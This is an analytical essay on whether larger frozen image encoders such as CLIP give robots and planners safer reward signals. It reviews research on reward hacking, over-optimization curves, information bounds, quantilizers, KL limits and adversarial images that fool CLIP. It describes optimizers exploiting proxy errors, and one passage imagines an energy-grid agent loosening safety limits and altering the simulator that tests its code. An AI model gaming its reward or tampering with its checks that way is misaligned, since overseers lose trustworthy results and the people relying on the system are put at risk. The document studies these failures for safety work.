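An encoder can rank every state correctly and still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a robot is meant to kneel, and CLIP gives kneeling images a cosine of 0.30, squatting images 0.27 and standing images 0.24. A robot that always squats averages 0.27, while one that kneels 40% of the time and stands for the rest averages 0.264, so the robot that never kneels scores higher. To prevent this, the encoder would have to give every image without kneeling exactly the same score. A larger encoder will not achieve this, because a cosine changes with almost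 any change in the picture. Baumli and colleagues' thresholded reward has only two values and could meet this condition, but only if every screen the agent can reach falls on the correct side of the threshold.

Excluding bad policies does not help much. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds for policies whose proxy score is close to the best, and for nearly deterministic policies. It does not hold for a finite set of policies, where a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, but an encoder's score is not guaranteed to be one.

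This theorem is weaker evidence against embedding-based objectives than it sounds. It applies equally to the smallest and largest CLIP models, so it doesn't show whether size helps. In the kneeling example, a perfect optimizer would also behave correctly, by kneeling all the time. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. For example, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable because some policy could solve climate change while neglecting the dishes, but no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

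*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less strict definition of hackability, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally. It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the 10,000-state example, the reference policy could pick a state at random, which reaches a goal 1% of the time. The policy that maximizes the proxy never reaches a goal, so the proxy is hackable even under this less strict definition, and it remains hackable until the wrong state scores below 1.

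### Objectives that leave something out

Optimists expect larger encoders to remove errors like the state scored at 1.1. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that have no such errors but are incomplete. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. A robot maximizes an objective that covers only some of these attributes.

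Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The system optimizes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If it continues the same shift, utility falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at 0.

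Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. To show that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large, they need two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns and gets harder and harder to raise. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, any objective that leaves out at least one attribute leads to this loss.

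A larger encoder can add attributes to the objective if the image contains evidence of them. For example, it may encode that the robot has knocked over a chair when a smaller one would not. It cannot add anything the camera misses, such as how hard the robot's knees hit the floor. A larger encoder therefore leaves fewer attributes out of the objective, but some are still missing, and in this model a single missing attribute is enough for the objective to fail under a strong enough optimizer.

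The model fits embedding scores imperfectly, though. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy always rises when a listed attribute does, so the robot always has a reason to seek more. But a cosine cannot exceed 1, and a distance to a goal image cannot fall below 0, so a robot that matched the goal image exactly would have no reason to use up more resources. In practice it will rarely match exactly, because the light or the background will differ, and it could keep disturbing the room to remove the last mismatches. That would probably still do less damage than pursuing a goal with no upper limit.

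Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent the loss. If the robot can keep every missing attribute at its starting value, gains on the proxy are real gains, but this is difficult to enforce for a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. A person can also revise the objective at regular intervals. For this to guarantee improvement, the robot must not waste resources, it must change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, and the person must choose the attributes that matter most at each revision. This is still possible with a frozen encoder, since the designer can rewrite the goal sentence.

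### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much a designer would have to tell an agent before it could safely optimize a fixed objective. An outcome in their model is everything that happens, such as the full sequence of a robot's future camera images. The true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer sends a message about $r^*$, which the agent uses to build its proxy $\hat{r}$. The message needs at least as many bits as the mutual information $I(r^*;\hat{r})$, which measures how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. A frozen encoder with a fixed goal sentence is a proxy of this kind because it never changes.

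#### What counts as catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues compare choosing a policy without information to optimizing a reward chosen without information. A humanoid controlled by a randomly initialized network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. They call the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information the "contemporary value" $V_0$. By contrast, a superintelligent robot that maximized a randomly initialized reward network, which turns camera images into scores, would rearrange the world to suit those arbitrary scores. They call the best average true reward from optimizing an uninformed reward the "primordial value" $\bar{V}$, and expect it to be close to zero in complex environments. They count any result below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ as a catastrophe, and place this threshold between $\bar{V}+\bar{\sigma}/2$ and $V_0$, where $\bar{\sigma}$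 is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes the uninformed reward.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call a definition of this kind problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which isn't obvious. They now compare the agent's result with the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent, and with the value of a very simple sequence of states unrelated to human preferences. In the game Minecraft, that sequence could be a world of random blocks in place of the city a player has built. The catastrophe is worse the further the agent moves the world from the first value towards the second. The bound on information still uses the older definition, so how alarming it is depends on whether a capable agent with an arbitrary goal really would ruin things.

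#### Attainability and the bound

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring the outcome about. The expected attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the average attainability over all the environments the designer considers possible. A complete history of the future has a tiny expected attainability. The designer of the kneeling robot does not know whether the floor will be wet, where the chairs will be or who will walk in, so most histories they might ask for will turn out to be impossible.

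Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues states that if the agent's average result reaches the safety threshold, then

$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar{V}+\bar{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

Here Bern(*p*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, and the KL divergence measures how different the two coins are. The theorem requires the true rewards of different outcomes to be independent draws from the same distribution, and to be independent of which outcomes are attainable.

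Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case that shows where the formula comes from. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only a small share are safe. The outcomes fall at random into *L* groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer must write the objective without knowing which. The agent learns which group it is and takes the highest-scoring outcome in it. For the agent to do well on average, the highest-scoring outcome must be safe in a good share of the *L* groups.

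A proxy that carried no information about the true reward would rank a safe outcome at the top of a group only as often as chance allows. The KL divergence gives the number of bits needed to raise that frequency from the chance level to the threshold. Because the rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another, so the designer needs this many bits for each of the *L* groups. Since each outcome is attainable with probability 1/*L*, the total equals the bits per group divided by that probability. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, a list of safe outcomes long enough that at least one is likely to be possible.

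Take a safety threshold of 0.5 and a baseline $\bar{V}+\bar{\sigma}/2$ of 0.01. The cost per group is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.82 - 0.49 \approx 2.3 \text{ bits}$$

If the easiest outcome to attain has a chance of one in a million, the designer must supply about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than many digital photographs. If the chance is one in a trillion, the figure is about 290 gigabytes. The baseline matters much less than attainability. Lowering it from 0.01 to one in a million raises the number of bits needed per group only to about 9.

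Marklund and colleagues give much higher figures for their example of a coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But terabytes may be what it takes to describe a history in full. By their own analysis, the number of bits needed per group depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a thousand is safe, 10 bits are enough to point to one, and terabytes would be necessary only if safe histories were almost unimaginably rare.

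#### Letting the agent generalize

The assumption of independent rewards makes the designer's job artificially hard. Someone who approves of a robot kneeling on a blue carpet will almost certainly approve of the same thing on a green one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which the agent is given a division of the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound is the same, except that it uses the attainability of the easiest cell instead of the easiest single outcome.

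A cell is at least as easy to attain as any outcome in it, and usually easier, so the bound can fall. Marklund and colleagues argue that it may not fall much. If similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, a cell is no easier to attain than one of its members, and the bound does not change.

The bound depends on how the cells are drawn. If one cell is "the robot kneels and nothing else of importance changes", the robot can attain it in nearly every room, and the bound drops to about 2.3 bits. The formula divides by the attainability of the easiest cell, so one such cell makes the theorem uninformative. The objective may still be unsafe, but this argument can't be used to show it. The argument is therefore weakest for narrow tasks with an easily reached good result, which are the tasks researchers have tested CLIP rewards on. It is stronger for a goal such as running an energy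 grid, one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, where the right result depends on a long series of unforeseen events. An agent rewarded for fewer outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that tests its code.

### What a larger encoder can contribute

The designer's message to a CLIP-based agent consists of the goal sentence and the encoder. "A humanoid robot kneeling" has 25 characters, or 200 bits at 8 bits per character. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, 200 bits would be enough only if some cell of outcomes had at least about a 1 in 86 chance of being attainable. The rest of the information about the goal must come from the encoder, which learned from captions what people mean by kneeling.

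The number of parameters also limits how much information an encoder can store. The largest encoder that Baumli and colleagues tested had 1.4 billion parameters, which can store at most 2.8 gigabytes at 16 bits each. That satisfies the bound down to an attainability of about one in ten billion. A longer task could quickly exceed this limit. Suppose each cell of outcomes is attainable only if a series of independent conditions all hold, each with probability one half. With thirty-four conditions, the bound would require more than 2.8 gigabytes. Doubling the encoder's size would make room for one more condition.

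But few of those 2.8 gigabytes are about what people want, since the encoder's weights also store what carpets, dogs and sunsets look like. Its random starting weights contain no information about the designer's wishes, and training can only add what is in the data. A larger network trained on the same captions may learn more of the human intentions they reveal, but it cannot learn intentions they never reveal. If captions rarely mention how hard a person's knees hit the floor, a hundred times as many parameters will not change that. Similarly, robot evaluators improved more from examples of failure than from doubling in size.

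### Three replies

The most direct reply to Marklund and colleagues is that real rewards are far from independent. Encoders work because similar images get similar embeddings, and people usually value similar things similarly. Theorem 2 allows for this only in an extreme form, with perfect generalization inside each cell and none between cells. If the agent can learn something about kneeling on grass from people's approval of kneeling on carpets, the true requirement could be much lower than the theorem implies.

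However, Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent knows the cells exactly, which favors the encoder. A real encoder has to learn which differences matter and can get them wrong. If the goal is a kneel and the encoder treats a deep squat as the same thing, the squat also gets a high score. Better generalization reduces how much information a designer must supply, but its mistakes give wrong states high scores. A larger encoder may make fewer of these mistakes, as the optimists claim.

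Another reply is that pretraining datasets are vast. If the average caption among CLIP's 400 million training pairs has 50 characters, the text alone comes to 20 gigabytes, and larger public datasets exist. A requirement of 290 kilobytes would then be easy to meet, and even 290 gigabytes would be within reach. The encoder also learned from pictures of the real world, while Marklund and colleagues assume that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward reveals. If the encoder reflects how rooms and bodies usually look, its designer doesn't need to plan for rooms that never occur. And people have shaped much of the world to suit themselves, so the outcomes within an agent's reach may be better than the theorem assumes.

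The numbers in the bound are very uncertain because nobody has measured how many bits about human preferences a caption dataset contains, or how attainable outcomes are in any real environment. Neither the bound nor the size of the training set is enough to determine whether a particular encoder is safe. The argument still shows that the designer must supply more information as the number of unforeseen situations the agent has to handle grows. Once the encoder is frozen, the designer can supply more only through the goal.

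The third reply is that real agents do not optimize fully. The agent in both theorems knows its environment perfectly and finds the best possible policy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot eventually maximizes its objective. A robot trained for 10 million steps falls far short of this, and Marklund and colleagues themselves show that a sufficiently limited agent can do better than having no agent, even with little information about the true reward. They also note that many deployed systems follow a fixed policy after training, so these systems are not explicitly optimizing anything.

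That last point is less reassuring for agents that plan. V-JEPA 2 and DINO-WM explicitly optimize the frozen score whenever they plan, though with a limited search and an imperfect world model, both of which engineers will improve. The theorems describe the end of that process. They don't establish how strong a planner has to be before it causes trouble, or whether a larger encoder raises that threshold enough to matter.

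These results also do not prove that every fixed embedding gives its highest score to a wrong state. Skalse and colleagues prove only that some pair of policies is ranked in the wrong order, and the other theorems depend on conditions that a simple task may not meet. In the 10,000-state example, lowering one score from 1.01 to 0.99 made the full search safe. A larger encoder could conceivably do the same for a particular task. The claim that a strong enough optimizer will defeat any encoder therefore also depends on whether real encoders score some wrong images as high as the goal, and on whether an agent can reach the states those images show. Researchers can test the first condition by searching for such images.

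## The case for limiting optimization to what the encoder can bear

In the 10,000-state example, the robot did best with about 460 draws, and a designer who knew that number could stop there. This illustrates the middle view between the optimists and their opponents, which is that a larger encoder is worth having because it allows more optimization before any further optimization starts to hurt, but the designer still has to keep the agent short of that point.

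The measurements behind this view come from language reward models trained on comparisons between written answers. Applying the curves to frozen image encoders is an inference, and parts of it are doubtful.

### Where the true score turns

Gao and colleagues measured how the true score changes as optimization against a fixed reward model increases. Paying people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they treated the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of these for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

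One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten candidate answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" highest, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. With 100 candidates, the top answer described a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it slightly higher than the sponge. The gold score is this erratic on single questions, but its average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls as the number of candidates grows.

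Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. Gao and colleagues fitted the average gold score with one curve for best-of-*n* and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, α sets how fast the score climbs at first and β how strongly it bends down. They chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is infinitely steep at *d* = 0, so it must be wrong near the start, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

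Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the proxy, keeping the policy and the number of comparisons the same. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so a larger proxy helped only by lowering β, the term they link to extremal error.

Setting the slope of the reinforcement-learning curve to zero shows what a smaller β is worth. The peak lies at

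$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the true score there is β*d*\*. The table uses made-up coefficients, with α = 1 and two values of β.

| *d* | KL divergence | True score, β = 0.5 | True score, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.4 (peak) | 2.0 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 403 | −10 | 5.0 (peak) |
| 55 | 2,981 | −55 | 0.0 |
| 148 | 22,026 | −223 | −37 |

Halving β moves the peak from 2.7 to 20 and allows about 55 times as much KL divergence before the true score starts to fall. Past the peak, the score still falls without limit in both columns, and an agent optimized far enough ends up worse than one that was never optimized.

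The same exponential makes the turning point hard to predict. If a designer estimates β at 0.25 but it is really 0.30, the peak is at about 10 rather than 20. An agent stopped at 20 would get a true score of 2.0, compared with 3.1 at the peak. The designer couldn't detect this decline from the proxy score, which kept climbing roughly in proportion to *d* in the experiments.

For best-of-*n* the peak is at α/2β, so halving β only doubles the distance to it. The number of candidates at the peak rises much more, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. With α = 1, the peak comes at about 6 candidates for β = 0.5, about 150 for β = 0.25 and about 24 million for β = 0.125.

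The experiments give little reason to trust the extrapolation that a large enough proxy would eliminate the turning point. If β kept falling by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, it would reach zero at some finite size, and beyond that the curve would never turn. But the largest proxy had the same architecture as the 6-billion-parameter gold model and half as many parameters, so it was approaching a copy of the model that defined the truth. A designer's intentions are not the output of such a network, and Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

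The number of comparisons mattered as well as proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance, and large proxies did not need many fewer comparisons than small ones to pass this threshold. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons changed nothing. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand the same amount of optimization, regardless of how they reached that error, but found only weak evidence for this. If it is true, accuracy is what matters, and increasing size is just one way to improve it.

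### What more data can buy

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how far a designer can safely optimize a proxy, given the amount of data used to build it. In their model, each possible answer's true reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The designer learns about these rewards only from *M* pairwise comparisons, and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point can be at most *K*.

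The argument is like picking the tallest person in a crowd. The tallest of *N* people stands about σ√(2 log *N*) above the average, so the gain depends on how many people the picker can really choose among. A KL budget of *K* allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ candidates. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* candidates, and the comparisons reveal nothing about anybody else. The smaller number sets the limit, so the average gain in true reward, Δ, satisfies

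$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Aouad and colleagues also construct a proxy whose gain grows at the same rate, so the bound is not just an artefact of a loose proof.

The formula suggests a KL budget of about log(*pM*). With 100,000 comparisons, that is 11.5 if *p* = 1 and 6.9 if *p* = 0.01. A tighter budget leaves some of the data unused, and a looser one can't bring any more true reward. More data helps slowly. When data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log *M*, which means raising *M* to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

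The bound does not depend on the size of the proxy. A larger network may extract more of the information in the comparisons, but in this model it cannot extract more than they contain. However, the model leaves out anything a network learned before it saw the comparisons, which for a frozen encoder is everything it learned. CLIP, for example, gets no comparisons from the designer. If each of its 400 million captioned images counted as one comparison, a very loose analogy, doubling the gain would take about 2.6 × 10³⁴ images.

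To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and, for each, found the highest true gain that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log *M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. For the two larger proxies, √log *M* was significantly better than log *M* with noise-free labels. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, √log *M* still explained about 95% of the variation.

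These results are good evidence of sharply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the fourth power. Over the tested range, the number of comparisons grew 500-fold but √log *M* grew by only 40%, and each fitted curve also had a free constant.

In this model the true gain levels off when the data runs out, whereas in the experiments of Gao and colleagues it fell. The difference arises because the proof uses a proxy that equals the expected true reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, any policy's average proxy score equals its average true score, so raising one raises the other. In the 10,000-state example, such a proxy would give a score of 0.01, the share of states that are goals, to a state the comparisons gave no evidence about. The actual proxy gave the wrong state 1.1. An over-optimized proxy is therefore overconfident about unfamiliar cases. A cosine similarity is not an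 estimate of expected reward, so nothing in its construction prevents this overconfidence.

### Carrying the curves over to image encoders

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on answers from the kind of policy that later optimized against those proxies. But a frozen encoder may be given unfamiliar images from the first step, as happened when CLIP was given the simulator's original colours. In that case, the true score may hardly rise before it falls, or may never rise.

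Limiting KL divergence from the starting policy also has a different effect on a robot. The language model already wrote fluent answers before optimization, so small changes were enough to improve them. A humanoid with a random policy flails on the floor and has to change almost everything it does before it can kneel. A limit tight enough to prevent contortions might prevent kneeling too. Designers could avoid this by starting from a policy that imitates people, but a CLIP reward was appealing because it needed no demonstrations.

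The experiments with images neither confirm nor contradict the curves. Baumli and colleagues saw proxy and true reward rise together, which would fit the early part of a Gao curve but also a curve with no turning point. The jump from 0% to 100% success on kneeling is harder to fit, because β changes smoothly with size, and so the true score at any fixed *d* does too. Success at kneeling could still jump if the robot needs some minimum quality of guidance to learn the movement at all, but the Gao curves don't describe such a threshold.

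### Keeping the agent short of the turn

Marklund and colleagues, whose bound on the information a safe objective needs is among the strongest arguments against fixed objectives, also prove a result in favour of limited optimization. They call it Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from a uniform choice among the best policies available to somebody with no information. It then picks the mix of policies *P* that maximizes

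$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat{r}] - D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $P_0$ is the starting mix, $\hat{r}$ is the proxy reward and λ is the optimization pressure. The theorem states that however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero with which the agent does better than the starting mix. The only condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

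The proof constructs a proxy by shrinking the true reward by a factor η and adding independent random noise. A small enough η makes the proxy carry arbitrarily little information about the true reward. At λ = 0, the true value rises with λ at a rate of η times the variance of true reward among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough increase in λ must raise the true value.

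The gain can be tiny. Suppose one of two policies is worth 1 and the other 0, and the designer doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the agent gets about 0.5025. The theorem refutes the claim that optimizing a poor proxy is always worse than doing nothing, but a designer can't use it to determine how large λ can safely be. It also doesn't cover an existing proxy such as CLIP. Independent noise is an unusually harmless kind of error, while an encoder's mistakes are systematic.

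#### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to a usable rule. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, and drew pairs of reward functions at random, using one as the true reward and mixtures of the two as proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. Because the rewards were random and the worlds tiny, that percentage is weak evidence about encoders, but the other experiments show that optimizing an imperfect proxy need not eventually lower the true reward.

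They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Optimization first moves the policy along the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches a face, it cannot go further that way, so it moves along the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The true reward rises as long as the movement makes an angle of less than 90° with the true reward's direction. Each new face turns the movement away from the proxy's direction, and one of these turns may push the angle past 90°, after which further optimization lowers the true reward.

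Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping method from this picture and prove that it avoids the drop. If a designer knows that the proxy's direction is within an angle θ of the true reward's, then no movement within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction can lower the true reward. The agent should stop as soon as its next move would fall outside that range.

This rule would save the robot with 10,000 states. The angle between its proxy and the true reward is about 6.3°, so moves within 83.7° of the proxy are safe. Suppose the robot starts out choosing every state with equal probability. Its first move shifts probability away from the 9,899 ordinary states until it chooses a goal 98.9% of the time and the wrong state 1.1% of the time. The next move would shift probability from the goals to the wrong state. This raises the proxy very slowly, because the proxy reward is 1.1 for the wrong state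 and 1 for each goal. The move is therefore at 89.4° to the proxy, which is outside the safe range, so the robot stops and succeeds 98.9% of the time. Without the rule, it would end up choosing the wrong state every time.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of θ, however. If a designer compared the proxy with the true objective on a sample that left out the state the proxy gets wrong, they would measure an angle of zero and allow the fatal move. The rule is also cautious, because it stops optimization once a loss is possible, whether or not one would occur.

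Under this rule, a more accurate encoder can bear more optimization. The correlation ρ used to compute EPIC distance is the cosine of an angle, so an EPIC distance of 0.5 corresponds to 60° and one of 0.32 to about 37°. If these were the relevant angles, the safe range would widen from 30° to 53°. But an angle measured on images from one agent's training is not an upper limit on the angle across all the states another agent could reach.

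#### Choosing at random from the best

A designer can also limit optimization by not requiring the agent to take the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed one such agent, a "quantilizer", in 2016. It starts with a distribution of actions the designer considers acceptable, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the starting distribution. If that distribution causes some kind of harm with probability *h*, the quantilizer causes it with probability at most *h*/*q*, however wrong the proxy is.

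With the 10,000 states and a uniform starting distribution, the top 1% contains the wrong state and 99 goals, so a robot that picks from it at random succeeds 99% of the time. With the top 0.1% it succeeds 90% of the time, and with only the single best state it always fails. The designer doesn't need to estimate the proxy's error, but does need a starting distribution that is already safe and sometimes completes the task. If random movements make a humanoid kneel once in a billion attempts, the top 1% will contain almost no kneeling.

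#### Refreshing the proxy

Every limit of this kind gives up some of what a stronger agent could achieve. The alternative is to update the proxy as the agent moves. People would judge what the optimized agent now does, and designers would train a new proxy on those judgments. If they do this *k* times at equal intervals, the reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

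The improvement is β*d* log *k*. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score at *d* = 7.4 is zero with one proxy and about 5.1 with four. Setting the slope to zero shows that the distance to the peak is proportional to *k*, so with four proxies the agent can go four times as far before the true score starts to fall.

Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay the same after every refresh and that the distances add up, and they expect the formula to fail when the intervals get too short. Refreshing does not reduce the part of the error that α captures.

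A frozen encoder, by definition, isn't updated with new judgments about the states a particular agent has reached. Rewriting the goal sentence or switching to a larger encoder doesn't add those judgments either.

### Errors with heavy tails

Most of these proposals measure optimization by KL divergence and assume that an agent close to its starting policy cannot have gone badly wrong. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, an explicit KL penalty acted just like early stopping, and the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and that a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while KL divergence stays small.

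*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that limiting a policy's KL divergence from the starting policy can fail to prevent over-optimization of a proxy. The paper treats the proxy as the true value plus an error, and calls a quantity heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but not exponentially rare. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy can reach any target average score within any KL limit above zero. If the true value is also light-tailed, the average true value of such policies becomes no better than the starting policy's as their KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

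Suppose the probability of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*², which is a heavy tail. An agent could make errors larger than a million occur once in 100,000 times. This would add at least 10 to its average proxy score but require a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 units, because the agent behaves normally the other 99,999 times. If the probability is instead $e^{-x}$, a light tail, raising the average by 10 requires at least 7.6 units, however the agent does it. A KL limit therefore restricts how much the agent can gain from errors when the tail is light, but hardly at all when it is heavy.

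Quantilizers have this problem too. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a nearly identical procedure, in which an agent chooses at random among all actions whose proxy score is above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. The guarantee of at most *h*/*q* harm still holds, but the benefit disappears. *Correlated Proxies* proposes limiting how far the agent's distribution over states moves, instead of its distribution over actions. Kwa and colleagues don't accept this either, arguing that KL divergence has the same weakness there.

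Experiments by Kwa and colleagues are more reassuring. They examined two open reward models for language, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from its starting point and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so exploiting errors this way is a very poor use of a KL budget for these models.

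Light-tailed error is not enough for safety, though. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues, however, saw the true value fall. The two groups studied different reward models, but the most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that real errors are not independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues also suspect. For example, an agent with a fixed KL budget may lose less reward by letting the quality of its ordinary behaviour slip than by giving up a rare exploit.

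The best defense of embedding-based objectives is that their scores are bounded. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. A cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so no agent can get an arbitrarily high average score from a one-in-a-million image.

A bound this loose still leaves room for exploitation. Suppose the cosines of the starting policy's images are normally distributed with a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Raising the mean to 0.30 by shifting all the scores upwards requires a KL divergence of 0.5. Now suppose that one image in a million shows a wrong state with a cosine of 1. Producing that image 2.8% of the time raises the mean by the same amount but requires a divergence of only about 0.26, so a penalty on KL divergence would steer the agent towards the wrong state. If the image were one in a trillion, the divergence would be about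 0.64, and shifting all the scores would require less. The protection a KL limit gives therefore depends on how highly real encoders score wrong images and how often an agent comes across them.

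## Whether larger encoders have fewer high-scoring wrong states

High-scoring wrong states should become rarer as encoders grow if they occur only because small encoders represent images poorly. If every fixed score has such states, a larger encoder will still have them, even though it is more accurate on ordinary images. Researchers can test this without training an agent by searching directly for images that score better than they should.

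### One picture that matches every caption

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for a single image that CLIP would match to many unrelated captions. They used a ViT-L/14 encoder to score images against captions giving the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. The real paintings had cosine similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own captions and at most 0.20 with the others. An image they optimized from random noise scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten captions, although a person would recognize nothing in it.

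They attribute this to the "modality gap": CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the shared space, so even a well-matched photograph and caption rarely score much above 0.3. Since the maximum is 1, this leaves a lot of room for an image unlike any photograph to score higher than the best real one.

The argument about KL limits depends on the size of the excess, and its example used a wrong image with a cosine of 1. With a cosine of 0.55 and the same starting policy, exploiting the image is the lower-KL way to raise the average score from 0.28 to 0.30 only if the policy already produces it at least about once in 30,000 images. A camera pointed at a robot will produce optimized noise far less often than that.

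An optimized image can also score highly for captions it wasn't made for. Freiberger and colleagues optimized one image for 25 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and it outscored 99.9% of the real photographs in those categories. On average, it also outscored 87% of the photographs in the other 975 categories, probably because many categories are related.

One of their searches used only the scores, as a planner would. Each round generated about 31 pictures with an image decoder, a network that turns a short code into a picture, and the next round searched near the better ones. After 18,000 rounds, or about 560,000 pictures, the best picture scored about 0.33 with nine of the ten titles. That is only slightly above the real paintings' scores, so the size of the error an optimizer finds depends heavily on how freely it can alter the picture.

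Freiberger and colleagues repeated the experiment on other encoders, making new images for each. The images clearly outscored real photographs on SigLIP and on BLIP, another successor to CLIP, but scored about the same as the photographs on RN50x64, a large convolutional CLIP model. The problem therefore affects more than one encoder, but these models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of size.

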